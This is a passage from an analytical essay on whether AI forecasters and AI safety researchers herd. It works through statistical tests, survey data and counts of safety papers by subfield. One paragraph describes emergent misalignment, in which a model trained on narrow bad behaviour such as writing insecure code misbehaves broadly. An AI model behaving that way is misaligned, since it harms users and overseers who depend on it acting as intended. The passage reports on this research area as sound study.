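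Murphy and colleagues also divided the total variation in forecasts into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 10 and another's on 20, and each has a standard deviation of 5. The variance within each forecast is 25, and the variance between their centres is 25, so disagreement makes up half of the total. Across LEAP's questions, disagreement made up 51 percent.

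So the experts are clearly not all copying one leader, but the figure might look the same if half of them were copying one person and half another. People who disagree can also share an error. The median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030, and only 23 percent of experts expected at least 90 percent. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 94 percent by September 2026 and seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem that month. Todd finds that superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred, which is good evidence that their errors are correlated but not that they copied each other.

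LEAP's experts are mostly not AI safety specialists. In the spring of 2026, their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding, but differences in definition can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 2050 and the AI Futures Project's dates. The disagreement in LEAP is therefore weak evidence about whether safety researchers think independently of each other, just as the 2022 deference survey is weak evidence about AI experts in general. Short timelines may spread within the safety community, or people who already believe in them may be drawn to it.

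Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. At the end, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was still 2060, while the experts' was 2046. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

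This is some evidence against strong pressure to conform, but only about 57 people answered that question, and their final forecasts don't show how far apart they started. Participants may also have cared more about their own group's opinion than the other group's. If so, people could have conformed within each group even though the gap between the groups lasted.

### A gap that halved

The average forecasts of LEAP's experts and superforecasters have recently moved closer together. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17.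 The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The superforecasters may have deferred to the experts, whose earlier forecasts the institute had published in November 2025. If news raised everyone's rating by 0.20, the superforecasters moved a further 0.19 toward the experts, closing about half of the original gap.

But the numbers fit equally well if neither group paid attention to the other. Suppose the year's evidence pointed to a rating of about 8.27, and everyone moved halfway from their earlier view to that rating. The experts would have ended at about 8.06 and the superforecasters at about 7.89, which is what happened. People who start further from that rating move further, so shared evidence alone can narrow a gap. The institute could tell the two explanations apart by showing the experts' forecasts to a randomly chosen half of the superforecasters before asking all of them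 again.

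## Could the analyst tests detect herding in AI forecasts?

No published study seems to have applied the tests for herding among analysts to AI forecasts. The closest work is an informal check of Metaculus predictions, which found little sign of herding and no sign that it increased as more people joined a question. It did find that users favor multiples of five and, even allowing for that, the current median. Economists could run their tests on some AI forecasts, but the most debated forecasts are the least suitable.

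### What the tests need

The S statistic measures how often forecasts overshoot the outcome in the direction away from the consensus. Calculating it requires dated individual forecasts, the consensus each forecaster could see at the time, and the outcomes.

Forecasts for the 2030s have no outcomes yet. 80,000 Hours counts nearly 2,000 responses to Metaculus's main AGI question, but even after AGI arrives they will all share one outcome. The only timelines we can score today are those that have already proved too early, and testing them would indicate anti-herding whatever forecasters were really doing. If the consensus was 2033 and someone said 2025, we know that she was too early, so she overshot in moving away from the consensus. Someone who said 2040 may have overshot too, but nobody can tell yet.

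Questions about next year's benchmark scores are much better. They resolve quickly, and one person can answer many of them.

Establishing which consensus people saw is harder. Metaculus shows users a community forecast, and *Analysing individual contributions* recomputed that forecast with each user left out, so a researcher with the full records could reconstruct it. But S excludes anyone who exactly matches the consensus, because they are neither above nor below it, so the test would miss the most thorough imitators. Metaculus may have quite a few of them, because users can score very well there just by copying the community forecast.

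S also doesn't work for yes-or-no questions. If an honest forecaster gives an event a 30 percent chance when the consensus is 20 percent, her forecast will be "too high" whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 70 percent of the time. A regression avoids this problem. The researcher counts the outcome as 0 or 100 percent, subtracts the forecast, and checks whether the error depends on the forecast's distance above or below the consensus. If people forecast 30 percent when the consensus is 20 percent, and the events happen 40 percent of the time, their forecasts were too close to the consensus. Clements also prefers a regression when each forecaster has made only a few forecasts.

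### A survey with known outcomes

A survey by AI Digest is a promising place to start. Around the beginning of 2025, it asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the results.

The 421 respondents were fairly typical of the AI safety community. About 73 percent reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80 percent of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters gave such AI more than a 10 percent chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Cotra came third and Wildeford 14th.

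| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
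| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four areas. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework.

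The revenue question shows how a survey can cause a shared error by itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an August number for OpenAI, while the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the survey's figure gives $14.1 billion, while tripling the correct one gives $19.2 billion. Anyone who trusted the survey's figure started too low, even if they never saw another forecast. Most of the error, though, came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

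Epoch AI doesn't report whether respondents could see each other's forecasts. If a researcher used the survey's own median as the consensus, S could never fall below one half, so the test would miss herding even if every respondent herded. On Cybench, everyone below the median of 62 percent was also below the outcome of 82 percent, so all of them count as having overshot. Even if nobody above the median overshot, S would still be one half. The same thing happens on every question, because the outcome lands on one side of the median and everyone on the other side has overshot. Pooling the questions doesn't help, because half the forecasts on each question are on each side of its median.

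Pierdzioch and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in their housing survey by repeating the test with the previous month's consensus, and they still found anti-herding. The AI Digest survey has no earlier round to use this way.

The survey data contain a common shock. While people were still responding, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The median FrontierMath forecast was around 30 percent below the eventual score before the announcement and around 10 percent above it afterwards. Without the response dates, a researcher might mistake the effect of this news for two groups of like-minded people. The organisers also updated the survey's reference scores a few weeks after it opened, so not everyone started from the same numbers.

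Some outcomes are uncertain too. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6 percent. The correction makes a forecast of 70 percent too low instead of too high, which changes how it counts in S. On FrontierMath, the starting score came from OpenAI's test and the final score from Epoch AI's, on which o3 had scored only 18.7 percent.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers more outcomes. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025, though some covered other subjects, such as climate change and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Experts had given a 21.4 percent probability to the score that AI reached on MATH, a mathematics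 benchmark, and superforecasters had given it 9.3 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, so their forecasts from before and after would be especially useful for detecting herding.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a website publishes a consensus forecast for each of five benchmarks. Another 75 people see the consensus and then make one forecast each, 15 per benchmark. None of these 75 forecasts exactly matches the consensus or the outcome.

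| Benchmark | Outcome relative to consensus | Forecasts above consensus | Of these, too high | Forecasts below consensus | Of these, too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Higher | 11 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | Higher | 11 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | Higher | 10 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| D | Lower | 4 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| E | Lower | 4 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Total | | 40 | 14 | 35 | 15 |

Most people moved away from the consensus in the right direction, but not far enough. Of the 40 forecasts above the consensus, 14 (35 percent) overshot the outcome. Of the 35 below it, 15 (43 percent) undershot. S is the average of the two percentages, about 0.39, which suggests herding.

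If nobody herds and all the forecasts are independent, Clements's formula gives S a standard error of ¼√(1/40 + 1/35), or about 0.058. The observed S is then 1.9 standard errors below one half (*z* ≈ −1.9). A gap at least that large, in either direction, would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time, which many researchers would call suggestive.

But the forecasts aren't independent, because each group of 15 shares an outcome. Suppose the result on benchmark A had been just below the consensus but still above the four low forecasts. All 11 high forecasts would then have been too high. The total number of high forecasts that overshot would rise from 14 to 23 and S would be 0.50, so changing one benchmark result would have removed all the evidence of herding.

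In the extreme case, everyone who answers a question is on the same side of the consensus and errs in the same direction. Fifteen forecasts on that question then give no more information than one. With three questions above the consensus and two below, the standard error would be about 0.23, and an S of 0.39 would mean almost nothing. Real forecasts will usually be somewhere between this and full independence. Resampling whole questions instead of individual forecasts would be a better way to estimate the uncertainty, but five questions are too few for that to work well.

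Published studies can have the same weakness. For US housing starts in the current year, Pierdzioch and colleagues report an S of 0.60 with a standard error of 0.006, based on about 6,100 forecasts covering only 21 years. If everyone had been right or wrong together each year, the standard error would have been about 0.11, and the result could easily have been luck. The AI Digest survey's roughly 2,400 numerical answers share just seven outcomes, so a standard error of 0.01, calculated as if the answers were independent, could be much too small.

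For this purpose, a hundred questions with 20 forecasters each would be much better than 20 questions with a hundred forecasters each. More questions would also let researchers test individuals. Allayioti and Garratt required at least ten forecasts from each person for a given currency and horizon, and nobody could have given that many numerical answers in the AI Digest survey.

### Are people with secure jobs bolder?

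S can't show why people herd. If they do it to protect their reputations, we would expect those with more to lose to stay closer to the consensus. A researcher could test this by estimating an equation such as:

boldness = *a* + *b*₁ × experience + *b*₂ × job security + *b*₃ × past accuracy + error

Boldness is the distance between a forecast and the consensus. Dividing it by the typical spread of forecasts on that question would make revenue and benchmark forecasts comparable. Job security could be measured as the number of months left on a contract or grant. If *b*₂ is positive, people with more job security make bolder forecasts than equally experienced and accurate people with less.

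The equation includes past accuracy because junior researchers may stay near the consensus due to weaker evidence rather than fear. But past accuracy is an imperfect measure of how good someone's evidence is on a new question, so it would help to calculate S separately for forecasters with and without secure jobs. If forecasters without secure jobs are closer to the consensus and have an S below one half, they are probably withholding something they know. If S is one half in both groups, they are probably closer to the consensus because they have weaker evidence.

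The right consensus to compare a forecast against may also differ from person to person. Someone who privately expects AGI in 2035 might publish a date of 2029 to agree with her boss, because everyone at her organisation expects it by then. She would still look bold compared with most AI experts. The test should therefore also measure how far her forecast is from the views of her employer or main funder.

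The AI Digest survey could support only a rough version of this test. It asked about experience, but the percentages above imply that only about 60 respondents had worked or studied in AI for more than five years. Epoch AI doesn't mention any data on contracts or grants. The survey also had a leaderboard, which may have encouraged some respondents to aim for a striking success.

### Can we predict how people will change their minds?

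Revision tests don't need outcomes, so they could work for forecasts about the 2030s. They rest on the rule that someone who uses all her evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next update. If she expects to become more confident next month that AGI will arrive by 2035, she already has a reason to be more confident today. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* applies this rule to AI forecasters.

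A researcher can check whether one revision predicts the next. Lifland's median, for example, moved earlier five times in a row before it moved later. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen one time in 16. But Lifland is an obvious example to pick because his forecast changed so much. FutureSearch found that in 2025 several other forecasters moved their dates later, so there was no simple trend that everyone should have anticipated.

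Median dates are also a poor choice for this test. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive between the start of 2027 and the end of 2036, and thinks it equally likely at any time in that period. Her median is the end of 2031. If 2027 passes without AGI, her median moves to the middle of 2032, though she has made no mistake. Anyone who studies timelines before AGI arrives sees only the cases in which it hasn't arrived yet, and in those cases the medians of even good forecasters tend to move later. A better test would track the probability of AGI by a fixed date and include the cases where the event happens. That is easier with nearer milestones, such as reaching a given benchmark score.

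If the test still finds that people's revisions are predictable, they are updating too slowly, but there are several possible reasons. For example, when new evidence justifies raising a probability from 20 to 40 percent, a forecaster might go to 30 percent now and 40 percent in three months. She may have been too busy to read the evidence properly. She may dislike admitting that she was so wrong, or worry that large changes make her look unreliable. Or she may be waiting for people she respects to revise their forecasts first. Only this last reason is herding, and even then she may be waiting because she thinks they know more.

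A researcher could look for herding by checking whether a person's revisions follow others' earlier revisions more closely than public news can explain. This test requires a good record of the news, and even then random errors can look like herding, as they can in economic forecasts.

People can also update too much. Allayioti and Garratt found that currency forecasters tended to overreact, and the overreaction was significant for all nine currencies at the six-month horizon. Epoch AI sees milder overreaction in the FrontierMath forecasts, which were too low before o3 and slightly too high after it.

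LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert survey, could eventually provide the data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that LEAP may help separate real updates from noise because it surveys the same people repeatedly. In spring 2026 LEAP repeated an earlier question, but that gives only one revision per person. Repeating the question again would show whether the first revision predicted the second.

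Studies that use the Delphi method may be even more useful. Participants answer anonymously, see feedback on the group's answers, and answer again, so the first round records their views before the feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions a review of 13 such studies on the future of AI. Anonymity should remove most of the reputational pressure, so if people still move toward the group, they are probably learning from it. A researcher could repeat the study with names attached and see whether people move further toward the group.

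### Estimating the pull toward others

Another approach is to build herding into a model and estimate how strong it is. *Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data* (Keppo and Satopää, 2024) assumes that forecasters care partly about being accurate and partly about being close to each other. Its model allows forecasters to share some information and update repeatedly, as AI forecasters do.

*Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* applies a similar idea to forecasts given as probability distributions, as AI timelines often are. In its model, herding makes experts centre their forecasts too close together and exaggerate their uncertainty. When each expert gives only one forecast, the model has infinitely many solutions if the forecasts are single numbers, but only two if they are distributions.

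When the researchers applied the model to European and US economic surveys, they found that experts put about 19 percent of their effort into matching each other. Herding rose from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply during the financial crisis, and rose again until 2019. But Clements tested forecasts from the same US survey and found no support for herding. The 19 percent estimate is therefore reliable only if the model's assumptions about what forecasters want and know are right.

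The AI Digest survey lets us check one of the model's predictions, because some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. If herding had made them exaggerate their uncertainty, more than 80 percent of the ranges should have contained the answer. About 77 percent of the 906 ranges did, from 58 percent for revenue to 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified. This is only weak evidence against herding, because overconfidence could have cancelled out its effect and there were only seven answers.

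### Asking a panel about itself

All of these tests assume that a forecast records what someone thinks about the world, but a survey can easily record something else. In a 2025 LEAP question, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Experts' answers for the rapid scenario averaged 23 percent. The institute reported this predicted share of the panel as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress.

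But two people can predict the same share of votes while disagreeing about how likely the outcome is, and the survey wouldn't reveal their disagreement. Suppose Priya thinks rapid progress is 20 percent likely. She expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it if it doesn't. Weighting the two cases by how likely she thinks they are, she predicts a share of 24 percent. Marcus thinks rapid progress is only 5 percent likely but that the panel is easily impressed. He expects everyone to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it if it doesn't, so he also predicts 24 percent.

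The best answer also depends on the scoring. The institute used squared errors, so Priya's best answer was the average, 24 percent. If it had used absolute errors, she should have said 10 percent, because she thinks that is the most likely share. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one panellist later said he had misread the question.

Two readers raised the problem in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the readers also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. People who doubted that much progress might still have anchored on it. Wording can have large effects. When researchers asked AI experts about automating all "occupations" instead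 of all "tasks", the median dates were more than 60 years later.

The institute's researchers defended the design by saying that they wanted a question they could eventually score, and that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. They also argued that it is useful to ask a stubborn panellist what his colleagues will say, because his own answer would be the same whatever happened. On the scenarios, they noted that the survey had told panellists to choose the closest match even if they disagreed with the descriptions, and that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. They added that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

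These are reasonable defences of the survey as a whole, but the question is still a bad way to find out how independent the panellists are. It rewards them for predicting each other's answers, so their own answers could cluster even if their private views were very different.

One of the critics suggested asking people first for their own probability and then, separately, what they think the panel will say. This would also help researchers study herding, because the second answer shows what each person believes the consensus is. If someone's public forecast differs from their private one, researchers could check whether it moved toward that perceived consensus.

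## Is AI safety research concentrated on a few agendas?

The tests for herding among forecasters don't work on research agendas, because they check whether forecasts overshoot an official outcome, and the choice of an agenda has no such outcome. But counting published papers on each agenda does at least show whether researchers cluster.

In 2026, researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the leading machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classified 2,328 of them (4.2 percent) as AI safety and assigned each to one of 17 subfields.

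| Subfield | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards (filters and other defences around a model) | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
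| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control (getting safe work from models that may be hostile) | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave so that people can study them) | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biological risk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

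The six largest subfields contain 89 percent of the papers. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. It would be 1 if every paper were in one subfield, and 1/17, or 0.059, if all 17 subfields were the same size. Here it is 0.282² + 0.196² + 0.128² and so on, or 0.164. A field with about six equal subfields would have the same index, since 1/0.164 is 6.1.

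### How the categories change the answer

An index of 0.164 sounds fairly concentrated, but it depends heavily on how the classifiers divided the field. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness both involve attacking models to find their weaknesses, so one could reasonably count them as a single subfield. One could also add safeguards, which defend against the same attacks. The combined subfield would have 783 papers and replace interpretability as the largest.

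Interpretability could just as reasonably be counted as several subfields. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, divides interpretability into 14 agendas, such as reverse-engineering a model's computation, detecting lies, and tracing behaviour back to training data. The last row below is based on the assumption that the 657 conference papers divide among those agendas in the same proportions as the work Arb Research lists.

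| How we sort the 2,328 papers | Index | Equivalent number of equal subfields |
|---|---|---|
| The original 17 subfields | 0.164 | 6.1 |
| Robustness and red-teaming merged | 0.195 | 5.1 |
| Safeguards merged with them too | 0.238 | 4.2 |
| Interpretability split into 14 agendas, nothing merged | 0.093 | 10.7 |

These rows all describe the same people doing the same work, so a concentration index is more useful for comparing two fields, or two years, than for deciding whether one field is too concentrated.

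*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The models classified 2,182 papers as AI safety and 4,226 as AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Safety looks clearly more concentrated, with a concentration index of 0.204 across 19 subfields, compared with 0.136 across 20 for ethics.

But Silva also sorts each field's subfields into seven broader groups, and on those the index is 0.242 for safety and 0.267 for ethics. Ethics scores higher because so many of its papers are about fairness. So safety is more concentrated than ethics only when the categories are narrow. This is some evidence that safety is not unusually narrow, though ethics is only one field and ethics researchers may herd too.

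Errors in sorting papers matter less than the choice of categories. When Silva had a second model repeat part of the sorting, its broad group matched the first model's for 85 percent of papers.

### Growth, and whether the field has narrowed

Both counts show very fast growth, especially between 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers at ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
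| 2020 | 26 (0.7% of all papers) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | Not counted |

If newcomers had mostly joined agendas that were already popular, we might expect the field to have narrowed as it grew. Silva's yearly figures allow a rough check. In 2020, 19 of the 34 safety papers were in the group that contains interpretability, and six were on agent foundations. Depending on how the other papers were divided, the index for the seven groups was between 0.36 and 0.38. By 2025, interpretability's group had fallen from 56 to 32.5 percent of papers and agent foundations from 18 to 0.6 percent. The index had fallen to between 0.23 and 0.33, so by this measure the field became broader.

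The same trend can also support the opposite conclusion, that the field became narrower. Silva describes it as a move from understanding models to attacking or constraining them, and puts three of the seven groups in the second category. Together, those three grew from 18 to 60 percent of safety papers. If we count them as one group, the index rises from 0.38 to 0.47.

The three groups should stay separate if the concern is that everyone relies on the same technique, because training a model to behave and testing it for weaknesses can fail for different reasons. Merging them makes more sense if the concern is that everyone assumes future AI will resemble today's language models.

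The two counts also differ on which subfield was largest in 2020. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's count, the group that includes interpretability already had more than half of the papers in 2020. Each count included only a few dozen papers that year, and Silva deliberately left out robustness work on narrow systems such as image classifiers, so a handful of borderline papers could explain much of the difference.

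Where the two counts agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a mistake in one could easily appear in the other. Both cover the same three conferences, use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are based only on titles and abstracts, and have nearly the same list of subfields.

### What conference papers miss

Conference proceedings are a poor record of some agendas. Much AI safety research appears in blog posts, company reports, workshop papers and preprints, and reviewers choose which of the papers submitted to conferences get in. A subfield may therefore be small in the first table because few people work on it, because its researchers publish elsewhere, or because reviewers dislike it.

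A review by Arb Research covers much of this missing work. For the year to November 2025, the team searched preprints that mention AI safety or alignment, the papers of about 120 safety researchers, and posts on two online forums where safety researchers publish. They sorted what they kept into agendas and, for most agendas, estimated the number of full-time staff. They call the review shallow because they spent about two hours on each entry.

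Excluding its entries on AI companies, the review contains 772 listings under 74 agendas. The concentration index across those agendas is 0.024, the value that about 42 agendas of equal size would give. The review also groups the agendas under seven broad headings. Across those headings, the index for the same listings is 0.222, about nine times as high.

| Agenda | Works listed | Estimated full-time staff |
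|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models during training | 18 | More than 500 |
| Red-teaming | 57 | 100 or more |
| Capability evaluations | 34 | 100 or more |
| Reverse-engineering models | 33 | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding (breaking a model's activity into simple features) | 44 | 50–100 |
| Control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Heuristic explanations (mathematical accounts of a network's behaviour) | 5 | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of aligned agents) | 6 | 3 |

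Interpretability makes up 26 percent of the listings, about the same as its share of conference papers. But control accounts for 2.8 percent of the listings, about seven times its share of conference papers. Agent foundations and related theory account for 8.4 percent of the listings, while agent foundations accounts for 1.2 percent of conference papers. The categories don't match exactly, but anyone who looked only at conferences would probably conclude that control and agent foundations had almost disappeared.

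The staff estimates suggest more concentration than the listings do. More than 500 people work on adjusting models during training, mostly at AI companies, yet the review lists only 18 works from that agenda. Companies need this work for their products and don't publish most of it. The learning-theoretic agenda has a third as many listings but only three people. Counting papers is a good way to measure what the field produces in public, but the staff estimates, though rough guesses, are a better measure of where researchers go.

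The review can list the same work under several agendas, and it includes only a selection of the work on each. After publication, a reader pointed out that one entry gave three papers titles that did not exist, though the links led to real work. The review has also grown from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800, while Arb Research estimates that the field grows by about 20 percent a year. Most of the increase must have come from a more thorough search, so the longer list does not show that research suddenly became more varied.

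Agendas are also hard to define. According to the review's *Methodology* page, similar methods or aims can define an agenda, but so can "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". The 2025 edition relies less on who leads an agenda and more on what kind of solution it offers. That is sensible for a guide to research, but it makes herding around a leader harder to see. If 50 people follow an admired researcher into four different methods, a list sorted by method would show four small clusters where a list sorted by leader would show one.

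### Closed networks

Researchers who mostly work with each other have more chances to influence each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures how separate safety researchers are from ethics researchers, using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people in the same group. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to group, the figure would have been about 50 percent.

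The figure is 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the two groups counts against each group's figure but only once in the total.

The study also reports that contact between the groups depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors are on 58 percent of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But randomly shuffling the group labels only lowered that figure to 52.9 percent. Most of this dependence arises because a few people in any research network have a great many co-authors, so the high rate of collaboration within groups is the stronger finding.

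Working in a closed network, like sharing a building, leads researchers to learn more from each other's choices and to worry more about their reputations. They know who will review their papers and write their references, and someone who doubts a popular agenda may never meet a respected person who shares that doubt.

However, people also choose co-authors because they already work on the same problem. Two interpretability researchers may write a paper together because each needs someone who understands interpretability, and a co-authorship record looks the same whether the shared interest or the friendship came first. This is Manski's reflection problem again. It would help to know when each researcher changed agendas, but co-authorship records don't include those dates.

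A closed network can also preserve variety. If safety researchers pay no attention to ethics researchers, they can't copy them, and the two groups may investigate different questions for years. In the cascade models, people reveal more of what they know when they can't see each other's early choices. Several closed groups could therefore explore more agendas than one well-connected field, although each group might be quite uniform.

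The study also can't show whether interpretability researchers copy each other, because it treats safety as one group. And it defines safety broadly. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers it labels as safety with her own classification, and only 27 percent were also safety papers by her narrower definition. Most of the others were about reliability or general machine learning. So the 73.5 percent figure describes a much larger population than the community of funders and researchers that Transformer wrote about.

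### Most of the growth comes from outside

Most safety papers now come from outside that small community, which we would not expect if its members were steering the whole field. In the three-conference count, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a detected tie to a listed safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked had one, or 16 percent. About 85 percent of the growth between those years therefore came from papers with no detected tie.

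They estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations, and including these would raise the 2026 share only to about 17 percent. Their list of organisations may also be incomplete, but it would have to omit most of the community to change the conclusion. No single organisation dominates the papers either. Google DeepMind, the most common affiliation, appears on 107 of the 2,328 papers.

This is good evidence against the idea that pressure from a few safety funders and employers explains the overall pattern, because a professor who has never applied to a safety funder has little reason to please one. It is weaker evidence against herding in general. Outside authors may still choose topics that conference reviewers currently like, for the sake of their careers. A small community can also influence many outsiders if it writes the papers those outsiders build on.

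A simpler explanation for much of the growth is that language models became widely available. Both counts of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Silva links the growth of red-teaming, alignment training and safeguards to the spread of chat models. Thousands of researchers could now attack, adjust or defend these models, and they would have noticed this without watching each other.

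Within the dedicated community, many organisations specialise in agendas that few others pursue. According to Arb Research's review, Timaeus studies how structure develops during training, Simplex studies the geometry of a model's internal representations, and Transluce works on AI tools that explain other AI systems. The Meaning Alignment Institute works on fitting AI to human practices rather than to a list of goals. We would not expect so many specialities if every new organisation had to copy an established one to survive.

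Counting organisations can still overstate the variety of research. Timaeus, Simplex and Transluce all try to explain what happens inside models, so a broad classification would group them together. An organisation also has reason to present its work as distinctive when it seeks funding, just as a researcher gains from naming a new agenda. The number of new organisations would be better evidence of variety if we also knew how many had joined the largest agendas.

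Emergent misalignment shows how quickly a new agenda can attract people. Researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in many other ways. Within a year, Arb Research's review listed 17 works on the subject and estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on it. This could be herding, but the result was surprising and easy to test, so the growth could also have come from many researchers taking an interest independently.

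### What herding would look like in the data

To detect herding, we need to know why newcomers choose the agendas they do. A newcomer might join a large agenda because it has produced good results, because the work takes few resources, or because it is useful. Herding would mean that an agenda's size attracts newcomers even after we account for those reasons.

One way to test this is to give each agenda a score:

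score = β × ln(size) + *c*₁ × results + *c*₂ × cost + *c*₃ × usefulness

Size is the number of people already working on the agenda, and ln is the natural logarithm. The odds that a newcomer picks agenda A over agenda B depend on the difference between their scores. A researcher would estimate β and the other weights from the choices that many newcomers made.

If agenda A has 300 people, agenda B has 100, and they are otherwise equally attractive, the odds in favour of A are 3 to the power of β.

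| β | Odds in favour of A | Of 100 newcomers, how many join A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 to 1 | 84 |

β can be above zero without herding, because most newcomers need a supervisor or an employer. If every established researcher takes on one newcomer, A will get three times as many newcomers as B, and β will be 1 even if no newcomer cares what is popular. A β above 1 would be stronger evidence of herding, but it might only show that colleagues and shared tools make work in a large agenda more productive, unless the measure of usefulness includes those benefits.

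Usefulness is also hard to measure fairly. Experts could rate each agenda, but if they have been following each other, they will rate the popular agendas highly. Under the equation, herding would then look like a sensible response to usefulness. It would be better to use ratings collected before an agenda became popular, or evidence that doesn't rely on opinion, such as whether independent teams have replicated the main results.

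The two published counts disagree about which agenda was biggest, but in both the early leader lost ground, so they don't support the simplest explanation, that newcomers crowd into whatever is already biggest. In Silva's count, interpretability's group led early and grew from 19 papers in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, but it would have needed more than 700 to keep its original share. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness began as the largest subfield and later lost its lead.

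This doesn't mean β is low, since chat models changed the cost and usefulness of different agendas at the same time. People may also join agendas that are growing instead of ones that are large. An agenda that grows from 5 to 50 people in a year may look more exciting than one that has had 300 for a decade, so a good test would include recent growth as well as size.

The data behind the three-conference count are public, so a simpler first step would be to compare the subfields of papers with and without ties to safety organisations. If both sets are spread across subfields in the same way, pressure within the safety community probably isn't the main cause of the clustering. If the papers with ties are much more concentrated, or follow changes in fashion more closely, the next step would be to check whether their authors privately think the popular agendas are the best ones.

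## Do money, jobs and training draw researchers to the same agendas?
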